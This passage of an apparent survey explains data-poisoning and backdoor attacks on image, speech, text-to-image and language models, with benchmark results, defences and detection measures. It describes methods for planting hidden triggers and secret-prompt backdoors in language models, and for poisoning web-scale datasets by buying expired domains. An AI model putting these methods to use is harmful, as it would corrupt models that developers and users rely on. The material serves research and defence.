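In 2026, Han and colleagues still included feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching among their representative attacks. Researchers have since worked mainly on the weaknesses of the bilevel approximation and on new uses for it.

Poisons can be less effective because the victim's retrained network never has exactly the weights the attacker prepared for. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) addresses this by searching near a trained surrogate for the weights at which the poisons work worst, then improving the poisons for those weights. The method can extend various existing attacks, but it searches only among networks of the same design, so it does not directly address an unknown design.

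Researchers can now also trace a pixel's effect through an entire training run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) did this for a 12-epoch run on CIFAR-10 that reached 92.4 percent accuracy on clean data. Its attack, which could alter up to 2.5 percent of the training images and aimed to make the classifier worse in general, lowered accuracy by 14 percent. The strongest earlier method lowered it by less than 1 percent. The exact gradient, once assumed to be out of reach for deep networks, can therefore be computed, but the method is not yet a better targeted attack. The altered images only had to stay within the valid brightness range, with no limit to keep them looking natural, and the training procedure must be adjusted so that its results change smoothly with the data.

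In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used influence functions, as Koh and Liang had in 2017, to estimate how a small edit to a training sample would shift the network's weights and to choose edits that shift them as the attacker wants. On CIFAR-10, they found that editing 0.2 percent of the training data could work about as well as inserting explicit poison samples, and that the edits transferred between network designs. But according to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), Infusion changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effect on transformers and language models diminished with longer training.

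Gradient matching has also been adapted to text. An attacker cannot change a word slightly, as they can a pixel's brightness, so *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) uses the same cosine objective to adjust the probability of each possible token, or piece of text, at each position, and then draws the poisons from those probabilities. The poisons taught language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters to give a secret reply to a secret prompt, although the secret never appeared in the training text. Poisons made up less than 0.005 percent of the training tokens, and the models that learned the secret had started from different random weights than the surrogate. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) uses gradient matching to write training text that makes a language model reveal private data from elsewhere in its training set.

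## Backdoors, other kinds of model and data protection

In *Poison Frogs*, the poisons collide with one unaltered picture. Poisons that collide with pictures carrying a trigger plant a backdoor instead. Ordinary backdoor poisons contain the trigger, so someone inspecting the training data may notice it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) kept the trigger out of the training data.

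### Hidden triggers

Their trigger is a small square patch of random colours. The attacker pastes it onto a picture s of the true class to get a patched picture s̃, and then looks for the poison p that solves

minimise ‖f(p) − f(s̃)‖², subject to |p<sub>j</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

where b is a base. This is the bounded version of feature collision with the patched picture as the target. The poison looks like its base and carries the base's label. (Saha and colleagues call the base class the "target category".)

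A single poison made this way may work only on the same picture with the patch in the same place. To make a trigger that works on new pictures and in any position, the attacker makes many poisons together, repeating three steps:

1. Draw new pictures of the true class and paste the patch onto each at a random position.
2. Pair each patched picture with a nearby poison in feature space, using every poison once.
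3. Take a gradient step that brings each poison closer to its partner, and clip any pixel that has moved too far.

The earlier example in the plane shows how one boundary can misclassify many patched pictures. Suppose the patch raises a picture's second feature by 3.5. The true-class samples at (2, 0) and (2, −1) then move to (2, 3.5) and (2, 2.5). The poisoned boundary y = x puts both in the base class but keeps the unpatched pictures in their true class. A real patch does not shift every picture equally, so some patched pictures are still classified correctly.

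Saha and colleagues tested ten random pairs of ImageNet classes on AlexNet, retraining only the last layer to tell the two classes apart. They used 800 clean training pictures per class and changed each pixel in the poisons by at most 16 levels. The patch covered less than 2 percent of each picture. With 100 poisons, the network misclassified 56 percent of patched pictures from the true class but classified 98 percent of clean pictures correctly. A network trained without poisons misclassified only about 1 percent of the patched pictures, so the patch hiding part of the object does not explain most of the errors.

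They also compared their attack with BadNets, an earlier backdoor attack whose poisoned pictures have a visible patch and wrong labels. The table gives the share of patched pictures that the network misclassified.

| Poisons | BadNets: visible patch, wrong labels | Hidden patch, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 78.6% |

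Results varied by about 15 percentage points between pairs of classes, so the differences between the columns mean little. Hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack in this setting.

The size of the patch mattered much more than the pixel bound. Doubling the patch's width raised the share of misclassified pictures from 56 to 88 percent, though a patch that large may cover part of the object. Doubling the bound to 32 levels raised the share only to 58 percent. The attack became harder with more classes. When the victim retrained the last layer for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the attack succeeded on 36 percent of patched pictures with 400 poisons and on 63 percent with 1,000.

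Unlike in the triggerless attack, the attacker doesn't have to choose the target in advance or have a copy of it, because the patch works on pictures they have never seen. But they have to add the patch to the input at test time, which is impossible in cases like the competitor's emails. They also need dozens or hundreds of poisons, while in the triggerless attack a single collision can be enough for one target.

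Both attacks depend on a fixed feature extractor. Saha and colleagues made poisons using features from an earlier layer of AlexNet, and the share of misclassified patched pictures fell from 50 to 35 percent when they retrained the last three layers instead of only the last. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that the attack is ineffective on networks trained from scratch. They replaced the collision with gradient matching, selected which images to poison, and retrained the surrogate while making the poisons. Theirs was the first hidden-trigger attack to work on such networks.

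### Anchors in speech

*DRL-CLBA*, the 2026 attack on speech classifiers, also makes its poisons collide with triggered samples, which it calls *anchors*. The trigger is a sound that a steganography network hides inside a recording of the true class. The attacker trains this network so that the combined recording stays close to the original and another network can recover the hidden sound. The hidden signal differs from one recording to the next, so a defender can't search for one fixed pattern.

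The attacker then takes recordings of the base class and alters them in small steps until their features approach those of an anchor. Saha and colleagues followed the gradient at each step. In *DRL-CLBA*, a network trained by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and reward, proposes the changes. For a recording x made from a base b, with an anchor's features a, the reward is

−λ<sub>1</sub>‖f(x) − a‖ − λ<sub>2</sub>‖x − b‖ + λ<sub>3</sub>c(x)

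where c(x) is 1 if the surrogate still assigns x to the base class and 0 otherwise. The first two terms are familiar from *Poison Frogs*, apart from the squares.

The third term conflicts with the first. If the surrogate assigns the anchor to its true class, a recording with exactly the same features cannot satisfy the third term, so the attack can achieve only a partial collision. Even so, removing the third term lowered the success rate on one network from 88 to 75 percent, which suggests that a closer collision does not always make a better poison. The paper's explanation is that a poison also has to remain typical of its base class.

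The tests covered keyword recognition, speaker verification and emotion recognition, with seven datasets and four network designs. Poisons made up 0.8 percent of the training data. The attack succeeded on 85 to 93 percent of triggered recordings in the keyword and speaker tasks, and on 72 to 86 percent in emotion recognition. Accuracy on clean recordings never fell by more than 1.7 percentage points. When the surrogate and the victim had different designs, the success rate was still 77 to 84 percent.

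*DRL-CLBA* beat the strongest of five other attacks by 3 to 21 points in all 28 combinations of dataset and network. Those attacks used different triggers and also altered the recordings differently, so the margin doesn't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

### Text-to-image models

A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures to link words to visual features, rather than sorting pictures into a fixed list of classes. Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago developed Nightshade, a tool for artists that attacks the link between words and features.

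Suppose an artist wants a model to draw cows when somebody asks for cars. Nightshade takes pictures of cars, with captions that mention cars, and a generated picture of a cow. It changes each car picture until its features are close to those of the cow picture, while limiting how visible the change is. The result still looks like a car and its caption is still true, so *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoning in text-to-image models, classes Nightshade as a clean-label attack. But a model that trains on the altered picture receives the features of a cow together with the word "car".

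These poisons have the same structure as the altered frogs, but a classifier maps features to a label, while a text-to-image model maps words to features. The mismatch therefore makes the text-to-image model draw the wrong thing when given the word.

About 50 pictures optimised with Nightshade are probably enough to make Stable Diffusion SDXL draw a cow when asked for a car, and the attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals. So few are enough partly because only a small share of a huge training set concerns any one concept. Ordinary pictures of a concept also vary widely in composition, as do their captions in wording, so their effects on the model partly cancel. Nightshade's pictures are consistent, so their effects add up, as those of the faint aeroplane did in the watermarked frogs.

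Later work has weakened Nightshade as a protection without disputing this mechanism. Anyone can run the tool, so in *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) made their own poisoned pictures and trained a network to recognise the changes. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, this network suppresses the content of a picture and amplifies the pattern the tool added. It then estimates the pattern and subtracts it. Foerster and colleagues detected 99.98 percent of Nightshade pictures with no false alarms on clean ones, and removed the poison effectively.

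Nightshade can therefore still affect a developer who trains on untreated pictures, but developers can filter it out if they expect it. This matters to many artists because, according to LightShed's project page, people have downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style, more than 8.8 million times.

### Protecting photographs of people

An earlier tool from the same university, Fawkes (2020), uses feature shifts to protect people from face recognition. Before posting a photograph, a person runs it through Fawkes, which moves the photograph's features towards those of somebody else while hardly changing its appearance. If a company trains a face recognition system on these photographs, the system learns to associate the person's name with the wrong region of feature space. It then fails to recognise an unaltered photograph of the person, because the features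 of that photograph lie outside that region.

Fawkes needs much more control over the data than a targeted attack does, because it has to keep the system from learning what the person normally looks like. If the company also has enough unaltered photographs of that person, its system can learn the right features from those.

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* that protective poisoning also gives the defender only one attempt. Once someone has copied a protected picture, its owner cannot strengthen the protection, while methods for removing it keep improving. Pleimling and colleagues gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with prompts such as "Denoise the image". This removed the protection in eight case studies covering six schemes, and it outperformed specialised methods in the four studies that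 compared them. One of those methods was LightShed, applied to pictures that the Mist scheme had protected against style imitation.

More capable editing models removed the protections better. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to make the protective changes survive editing by using the editing model in the process that created them, but the model still removed them. The case studies did not include Nightshade or Fawkes, so the evidence against those two tools is indirect. But both rely on small changes of the same general kind, and the removal method requires no knowledge of the scheme it removes.

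Protections and ways around them are also being developed for vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. Somebody could fine-tune such a model on private photographs so that it identifies the people in them and their affiliations. *DP^2-VL* (2026) protects the photographs by shifting their features beforehand. Part of the protection survived JPEG compression, but it weakened noticeably under DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a generative model. One hundred steps were enough to weaken it. Stronger treatment helped the person fine-tuning the model little more, perhaps because it also damaged the details that reveal identity.

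### Watermarks that declare a poison

Protective poisons create a problem for people who have permission to use the data. A research laboratory might unknowingly train on a protected collection and end up with a useless model. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, propose marking poisoned data so that authorised users can recognise it.

This kind of watermark is a pattern that marks the data as poisoned and that someone with a secret key can detect. It is unrelated to the faint copy of the target in *Poison Frogs*. It also differs from an ownership watermark, which lets an owner show that somebody used their data. An owner can make one by planting a harmless backdoor in the dataset. If a suspect model reacts to the trigger, it was probably trained on that dataset.

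In the scheme of Zhu, Yu and Gao, the key ζ is a list of numbers, one for each of the d pixel values in a picture x. The detector computes the score ζ · x and compares it with a threshold. The watermark changes q of the pixel values by up to ε<sub>w</sub>, always in the direction that raises the score.

Suppose the key consists of random signs, +1 or −1. The watermark then raises the score by qε<sub>w</sub>, because its small changes all add up. The pixels of a clean picture are unrelated to the key, so their contributions mostly cancel and leave a chance variation that grows only with √d. The watermark becomes detectable when qε<sub>w</sub> is large compared with this variation. The same arithmetic allowed tiny pixel changes to close a large gap in feature space.

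Zhu, Yu and Gao analyse two cases. A third party can add the watermark to data that somebody has already poisoned, or the poisoner can make both together and reserve separate pixels for each. A watermarked picture scores higher than a clean one with a probability above 1 − 2ω if

q > (1/ε<sub>w</sub>)√(2d log(1/ω)) when a third party adds the watermark, and

q > (2/ε<sub>w</sub>²) log(1/ω) when the poisoner makes both together.

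The requirement on a watermark made together with the poison doesn't depend on d, because the random variation comes only from the q reserved pixel values.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. With a limit of 16 brightness levels and ω = 0.05, the 90 percent guarantee requires changing about 2,160 of them if a third party adds the watermark after the poisoning, and about 1,520 if the poisoner adds it while making the poison. With a limit of 8 levels, both formulas require more values than the picture has, so they give no guarantee. Larger pictures are easier to mark. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with a limit of 8 levels, a third party would need to change about 20 percent of the values and the poisoner about 4 percent.

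These formulas assume a separate key for each picture, which would be impractical for a large dataset. Zhu, Yu and Gao therefore also prove results for one watermark and one key shared by all pictures. The required lengths grow in the same way, but the guarantee covers most pictures rather than all of them. It extends to new pictures from the same source if the number of samples is large enough relative to d.

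The poison must also still work after watermarking. The table shows this for Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack, on CIFAR-10 with limits of 16 levels. Detection is the estimated probability that a watermarked picture scores higher than a clean one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

| Pixel values in the watermark | Added afterwards: detection | Added afterwards: attack success | Made together: detection | Made together: attack success |
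|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.2% | 93.0% | 92.9% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 92.4% | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 22.5% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 9.8% |

Without a watermark, the attack succeeded 95.0 percent of the time. Detection was nearly perfect with far fewer pixel values than the formulas require. A watermark made together with the poison is easier to detect, but it leaves fewer pixels for the poison. The poison stays effective only if q grows no faster than √d/ε<sub>p</sub>, where ε<sub>p</sub> is the poison's pixel bound. A watermark added afterwards doesn't reduce the number of pixels available for the poison, but the total change to a pixel can then reach ε<sub>w</sub> + ε<sub>p</sub>, so the change is easier to see.

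The proof that the poison survives rests on stronger assumptions than the proof of detection. It assumes a fully connected network that separates two classes and fits its training data as well as possible, a large dataset, and a poison that already works. The experiments suggest that the result holds more widely, since they used ten classes and standard image networks, but they covered only poisons that lower overall accuracy and backdoors. Zhu, Yu and Gao mention Nightshade and Glaze as reasons for their work but did not run the main experiments on them.

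Keeping the key secret also gives only limited protection. Zhu, Yu and Gao prove that a randomly chosen key gives the same expected score for watermarked and clean pictures, and random keys did no better than guessing in their tests. But if thousands of pictures carry the same watermark, an opponent without the key could average them to blur their contents and leave the shared pattern, then try to subtract it.

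## How often the attacks succeed under common test conditions

Published success rates for feature collision alone range from 0 to 100 percent. The tests differed in network, dataset, training method, number of poisons and allowed pixel changes, so we can't tell from these rates which attack is strongest. To find out how much the test conditions mattered, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the main attacks in a single framework. They first recreated each attack in its original setting, then changed one condition at a time, and finally built a benchmark that tests every attack on the same task.

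### Why the original results were hard to compare

Zhu and colleagues compared Convex Polytope with feature collision, but only Convex Polytope had to respect a pixel bound. The collision attack was penalized for large changes but had no fixed limit. The original tests also covered few pairs of classes. Most of the collision experiments on CIFAR-10 paired aeroplanes with frogs, and the Convex Polytope experiments used only frogs and ships. The two sets of experiments had 30 and 50 trials each, always on the same pretrained networks. With 30 trials, a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

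Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per experiment, which keeps the standard error of the success rate to 5 percentage points or less. For each trial, they randomly chose one of ten trained copies of the network, a target, a base class and the bases.

In their baseline test of feature collision, they fine-tuned all layers of the small AlexNet from *Poison Frogs*, using 50 poisons and a 30 percent watermark. The attack succeeded in 92 percent of trials. With only aeroplanes as targets and frogs as bases, it succeeded in 80 percent, compared with 53 percent in the original 2018 experiments. They fine-tuned for 20 epochs instead of ten, which may explain part of the difference. In the baseline test of Convex Polytope, they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-18, using five poisons, and the attack succeeded in 88 percent of trials.

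### Changing one condition at a time

Each row of the table shows the success rate after one change to the baseline.

| Change | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Pretraining with augmentation and SGD | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (same as baseline) |
| Pixel bound of 8 levels | 7% | 80% |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
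| Victim network the attacker has not seen | 4% | 16% |
| Target mirrored at test time | 7% | 40% |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way to train image networks. The original experiments used Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight. For Convex Polytope with augmentation and SGD, Schwarzschild and colleagues report a success rate of 19.09 percent in their main text but 12.00 percent in an appendix table. The figure above is from the appendix, which also lists a matching drop of 76 points from the baseline. A rate of 19.09 percent is impossible with 100 trials, which can only give whole percentages.

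Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison. This was true for Convex Polytope, which, with augmentation, succeeded in 37 percent of trials using Adam but only 12 percent using SGD. Feature collision succeeded in 42 percent of trials with Adam and 51 percent with SGD, a difference that could be chance. Feature collision's drop from 92 percent therefore seems to come from augmentation, or from the rescaling of pixel values that the researchers introduced at the same time.

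Feature collision failed almost every time when a ResNet-18 replaced the small AlexNet. The victim in the test on an unseen network was also a ResNet-18. Because the attack did equally badly when the attacker knew the victim was a ResNet-18, the 4 percent success rate in that test doesn't show how much the attacker lost by not knowing the network. The loss is clearer for Convex Polytope, which worked well on the ResNet-18 for which the attacker had made the poisons but succeeded in only 16 percent of trials on a MobileNetV2.

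The pixel bound reduced the success of feature collision far more than that of Convex Polytope. In full fine-tuning, the collision attack relies on its watermark, and a watermark at 30 percent opacity typically changes pixels by more than the 8 levels allowed. Convex Polytope uses no watermark, and its victim retrained only the last layer.

In the row with a different pretraining dataset, the victim was pretrained on CIFAR-100, whose classes differ from CIFAR-10's, and then adapted to CIFAR-10. This is closer to how people normally use transfer learning. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggested that proper transfer learning may be less vulnerable, but Convex Polytope succeeded in every trial. The two attacks' results probably differ here because the Convex Polytope victim's feature extractor stayed frozen, while all the collision victim's layers had to change to learn the new classes.

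Mirroring the target image is a simple substitute for photographing the same object again. Schwarzschild and colleagues regarded the success rate on mirrored images as an upper limit on how well these poisons would work on a new photograph, which would differ more from the original. An attacker who wants a particular car misclassified on the road would therefore need something like the version of Bullseye Polytope that uses several views of the target.

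### The benchmark

The benchmark has two kinds of test. Both limit the change to each pixel to 8 levels and use augmentation during training. In the transfer-learning test, the victim freezes a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 250 from each class, of which 25 are poisons. In the white-box case, the attacker has a copy of the ResNet-18. For the black-box case, Schwarzschild and colleagues test the same poisons on a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2 and average the results. In the from-scratch test, 500 of the 50,000 training pictures are poisons, and they average the results over all three network designs. They test every attack on the same 100 random combinations of target and bases.

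| Attack | Transfer, white box | Transfer, black box | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0% | 7.0% | 1.33% |
| Convex Polytope | 33.0% | 7.0% | 0.67% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26.0% |

These figures match the online leaderboard from Schwarzschild and colleagues. A second table in the paper's appendix has lower transfer-learning results for feature collision (16.0 and 3.5 percent) and Convex Polytope (24.0 and 4.5 percent), but the ranking is the same in both tables.

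Some of the successes would probably occur without poisons. The benchmark draws its targets at random, and Schwarzschild and colleagues mention no step that removes pictures the clean network already misclassifies. In the transfer-learning test, the clean ResNet-18 gets about 20 percent of test pictures wrong. A randomly chosen base class matches the network's wrong answer one time in nine, so about 2 percent of trials would count as successes anyway. For the black-box networks, the figure is about 2.5 percent. Networks trained from scratch are more accurate, and the figure for ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 is 0.6 to 0.7 percent. Feature collision's 1.33 percent is four successes in 300 trials, which is hard to distinguish from no effect.

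A similar test on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, produced a different ranking. Feature collision succeeded in 49 percent of white-box trials and Convex Polytope in only 14 percent. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in all of them, and in 44 percent of trials on networks trained from scratch, compared with 32 percent for gradient matching. There were only 25 from-scratch trials per attack, so the last two figures are too close to separate. In the black-box test, no attack exceeded 10.5 percent. (The leaderboard lists 32 percent for feature collision in that test, but both tables in the paper have 2 percent.)

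Results vary somewhat even under a shared protocol. Geiping and colleagues measured an average success rate of 29.67 percent for gradient matching on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, compared with 26 percent in the table. The whole difference comes from MobileNetV2, where they had 36 successes in 100 trials and Schwarzschild and colleagues had 25. When Geiping and colleagues used six surrogates of mixed designs, their average rose to 40.67 percent.

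Han and colleagues followed the same protocol in 2026. Gradient matching succeeded against ResNet-18 in 75 percent of their trials with a bound of 8 levels, 95 percent with 16 and 100 percent with 22. The earlier result at 8 levels was 45 percent. Han and colleagues ran only 20 trials, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, so details of the implementation or training probably matter too. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 30 percent of their trials on TinyImageNet networks trained from scratch, a lower rate than in the benchmark.

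### Percentages and numbers of poisons

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested larger numbers of poisons in the transfer-learning setting, keeping the training set at 2,500 pictures. In one version of each attack, the attacker made the poisons using an ensemble of network designs instead of a single one.

| Poisons | Collision, white box | Collision, black box | Ensemble collision, white box | Ensemble collision, black box |
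|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 7% | 17% | 19.5% |
| 100 | 59% | 5% | 40% | 33% |
| 250 | 93% | 17% | 79% | 69% |

Feature collision's success rate rose from 22 to 93 percent when the budget increased to 250 poisons, so its low benchmark scores partly reflect the small number of poisons. With 250 poisons, Convex Polytope reached 49 percent in the white-box test and 37 percent in the black-box test with an ensemble. Feature collision is an exception to Schwarzschild and colleagues' remark that raising the budget almost always brought only a small improvement.

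However, the training set has only 250 pictures of each class, and all the poisons come from the base class, so an attacker with 250 poisons has altered every picture of that class. The black-box figure of 69 percent may also overstate the attack's success. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't list the designs in the ensemble, and if it included VGG11 and MobileNetV2, the attacker already knew the victims' designs.

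Researchers usually state the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. To test whether a percentage is enough to describe the budget, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1 percent and increased the training set from 500 pictures to 50,000. In the baseline settings, feature collision's success rate rose from 46 to 78 percent, while Convex Polytope's fell from 100 to 26 percent. At 20,000 pictures, both attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time. The choice of dataset size could therefore make either attack look stronger than the other.

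The success rate depends on the size of the training set as well as the number of poisons. In the benchmark's white-box setting, 250 collision poisons succeeded in 93 percent of trials when the training set had 2,500 pictures, but in only 14 percent when it had 25,000. With 500 poisons among 50,000 pictures, the rate was 18 percent, close to the 15 percent that Han and colleagues measured in 2026 with the same number of poisons and the same pixel bound.

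Language models show a different pattern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. The backdoor worked in all of them with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

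This doesn't mean 250 poisons would be enough for a targeted attack on a large image dataset. The backdoor documents openly contained both the trigger and the gibberish, and ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding clean text does little to weaken the association between them. In a collision attack, each added clean picture of the target's true class may lie near the target and help keep it on the correct side of the boundary. Aghakhani and colleagues found such neighbours in many of their failed attacks.

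### Why some targets are harder than others

Success rates also vary widely between targets, so an average over random targets is a poor guide to any particular one. In a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues (also circulated as *Not All Samples Are Equal*), 900 gradient-matching attacks had an average success rate of 78.94 percent. Of these attacks, 58.67 percent succeeded in every run, while 17.44 percent succeeded in less than 40 percent of runs.

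Xu and colleagues wanted to predict the difficulty of a target without carrying out an attack. Their main measure is *ergodic prediction accuracy*, or EPA. They train M networks on clean data for N epochs each and check after every epoch whether the network classifies the target t correctly:

EPA = (1/MN) Σ<sub>m</sub> Σ<sub>n</sub> 1[f<sub>m,n</sub>(t) = true class]

Here f<sub>m,n</sub> is network m after epoch n, and the bracket equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A picture that the networks learn early and never forget has an EPA close to 1 and should be hard to poison. Among three photographs of cars, the attack succeeded in 22 percent of runs on the one with an EPA of 0.999, 90 percent on the one with 0.68, and 99 percent on the one with 0.03.

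Clean networks nearly always misclassify the third car, so an attack on it needs to change little. If the clean network already assigns a target to the base class, the attack succeeds automatically. Xu and colleagues found 1,135 such cases among 9,000 combinations of target and base class and removed them from some of their later comparisons. Any that remain in the comparison by EPA would exaggerate the difference between easy and hard targets. Their transfer-learning test avoids most of this problem because it used only targets that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. In that test, targets had an average EPA of 0.41 when collision attacks succeeded and 0.73 when they failed.

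EPA works well for comparing extremes but much less well for ordinary targets. For 200 aeroplanes that Xu and colleagues chose at random, the correlation between EPA and the success rate was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope and only −0.14 for gradient matching. A straight-line relationship with EPA therefore accounts for about 26 percent of the variation in success rate for the first attack and 2 percent for the second (the squares of the correlations). The second correlation is too weak to predict much about an individual picture, although Xu and colleagues describe the correlations as consistent.

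A defender who doesn't know a picture's true class can instead measure how often the networks give their most common answer, which Xu and colleagues call the dominant prediction score. This score agrees well with EPA for easy pictures. Among the fifth of CIFAR-10 test pictures with the highest scores, the most common answer was correct for 99.55 percent. The score's correlation with the success of gradient matching was even weaker, at −0.095.

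Neither score depends on the base class, although the base class affects how often the attack succeeds. Gradient matching succeeded 57 percent of the time with the hardest base class and 74 percent with the easiest, averaged over the aeroplanes with the highest and lowest EPA. Xu and colleagues therefore added two measures that take the base class into account.

The *poisoning distance* δ measures how far the weights of a clean network must move before it misclassifies the target as intended. Let w be the clean weights and g the gradient of the loss on the target labelled as the base class. Then

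δ = min{η > 0 : f(t; w − ηg) = base class}

This is the smallest single step along the gradient that changes the network's prediction. A defender can find it by trying a step, then repeatedly halving the interval in which the prediction changes. The search takes 1.3 seconds for one target and all nine base classes and requires only the network's weights.

The other measure, τ, is a lower limit on the share of poisons needed to keep a network at the altered weights. Training on clean data pulls the weights away from that point, and each poison can pull back only with limited strength, so a small number can't offset the clean data. Xu and colleagues estimate τ by taking the dot product of the altered weights and the average gradient on the clean data, then dividing by a constant that depends on the number of classes. If the result is negative, τ is zero. Reaching this limit doesn't guarantee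 success, because the attacker also has to find suitable poisons and the victim's training has to arrive at those weights.

For each true class, Xu and colleagues compared the hardest base class with the easiest. Both δ and τ were higher for the hardest in eight of ten cases, as expected, but the averages were often close. For aeroplanes, δ averaged 0.119 for the hardest base class and 0.105 for the easiest, with standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.030. The two measures can help rank groups of attacks, but they will put many individual cases in the wrong order.

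Adding more poisons helps little with the hardest targets. Xu and colleagues tested gradient matching on the ten CIFAR-10 targets with the highest EPA, which were the hardest, and the ten with the lowest, which were the easiest. On the hardest targets, the attack succeeded 64 percent of the time with 1 percent of the data poisoned and 73 percent of the time with 5 percent poisoned. On the easiest, it succeeded 70 percent of the time with only 0.1 percent poisoned. An attacker who can choose the target may therefore gain more by picking an easy one than by using fifty times as many poisons.

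EPA also separated hard from easy targets on VGG-13, another network design. With birds as the base class, gradient matching succeeded on 22 percent of the hard targets and all of the easy ones. EPA failed to predict difficulty on TinyImageNet. For one base class, the attack succeeded 66 percent of the time on targets with a high EPA and 25 percent on those with a low EPA, the reverse of what the measure predicts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since TinyImageNet has only 500 training pictures per class and the networks' predictions during training are less stable.

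### How many poisons an attacker could place

Schwarzschild and colleagues estimated how much a single website could contribute to a dataset by searching Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counting the sources of the first 100 results. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 pictures (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs). The five largest sources together supplied only 20 of the frog pictures. An attacker who controls one website would therefore struggle to supply a tenth of a class, the share the benchmark allows in both of its CIFAR-10 tests. The count doesn't measure what an attacker could supply by posting pictures on many sites.

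Poisoned pictures can make up a far larger share of the base class than of the whole dataset. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, a tenth of one class is 0.01 percent of the total. When Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.05 percent of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they altered about half as many pictures as an average class contains, all from the base class. That number is small compared with ImageNet, but an attacker would find it very hard to reach by posting pictures and waiting for someone to collect them.

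Attackers can also poison datasets collected from the whole web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied datasets that consist of a list of web addresses and captions, so users have to download the pictures from the original sites. Some of the sites' domain names have expired since the list was made, and an attacker can buy them and put different pictures at the same addresses. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, cost no more than 60 dollars a year. For 1,000 dollars, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05 percent of LAION-400M and 0.1 percent of COYO-700M, a similar collection.

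The attacker can't change the captions, but nobody checks whether the new picture matches the old caption. The attacker can therefore put the unaltered target under a caption that names the base class, without using feature collision or a watermark. This amounts to adding a mislabelled copy of the target, which a human annotator would have prevented.

Carlini and colleagues simulated this attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten classes, such as "apple". For each class, they found 1,000 pictures that had the class name in their captions and were hosted on domains they could afford, then replaced them all with copies of one unrelated image. They then trained a model that matches pictures with text, and it assigned six of the ten images to the intended class. The 1,000 copies of each image made up 0.00025 percent of the dataset, a far smaller share than in the CIFAR-10 tests,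 but they were twice as many as the poisons in the from-scratch benchmark.

People still downloaded these datasets often enough for such an attack to reach them. Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains for each of ten datasets, recorded requests for the missing pictures, and estimated that they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. They then warned the maintainers, who added the recommended checks to six of the datasets. These checks let a downloader detect whether a picture has changed.

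Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the method. They searched for domains that had changed both owner and pictures. In Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million pictures, they found one such domain, whose new owner, a domain squatter, had replaced every picture with an advertisement. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M either, although they could inspect only a sample of its millions of changed domains.

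## What a person inspecting the data can and cannot see

Suppose an inspector examines the CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 pictures, and 50 of the frog pictures are poisons meant to make a network misclassify one picture of an aeroplane. The inspector can check the labels, look for signs of tampering and measure the trained network's accuracy. These checks catch many kinds of poisoning, but a well-made clean-label poison can pass all of them.

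### What the usual checks reveal

Checking labels works well against attacks that change them. In *META-SIFT* (2022), Zeng, Pan and colleagues gave 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures each, a tenth of which were poisons from one of 16 attacks. The professionals caught 91.67 percent of the poisons when the attack changed only the labels, and about 89 percent when it changed both labels and pictures. When it changed only the pictures, they missed more than 86 percent, compared with the 90 percent they would have missed by flagging a tenth of the pictures at random.

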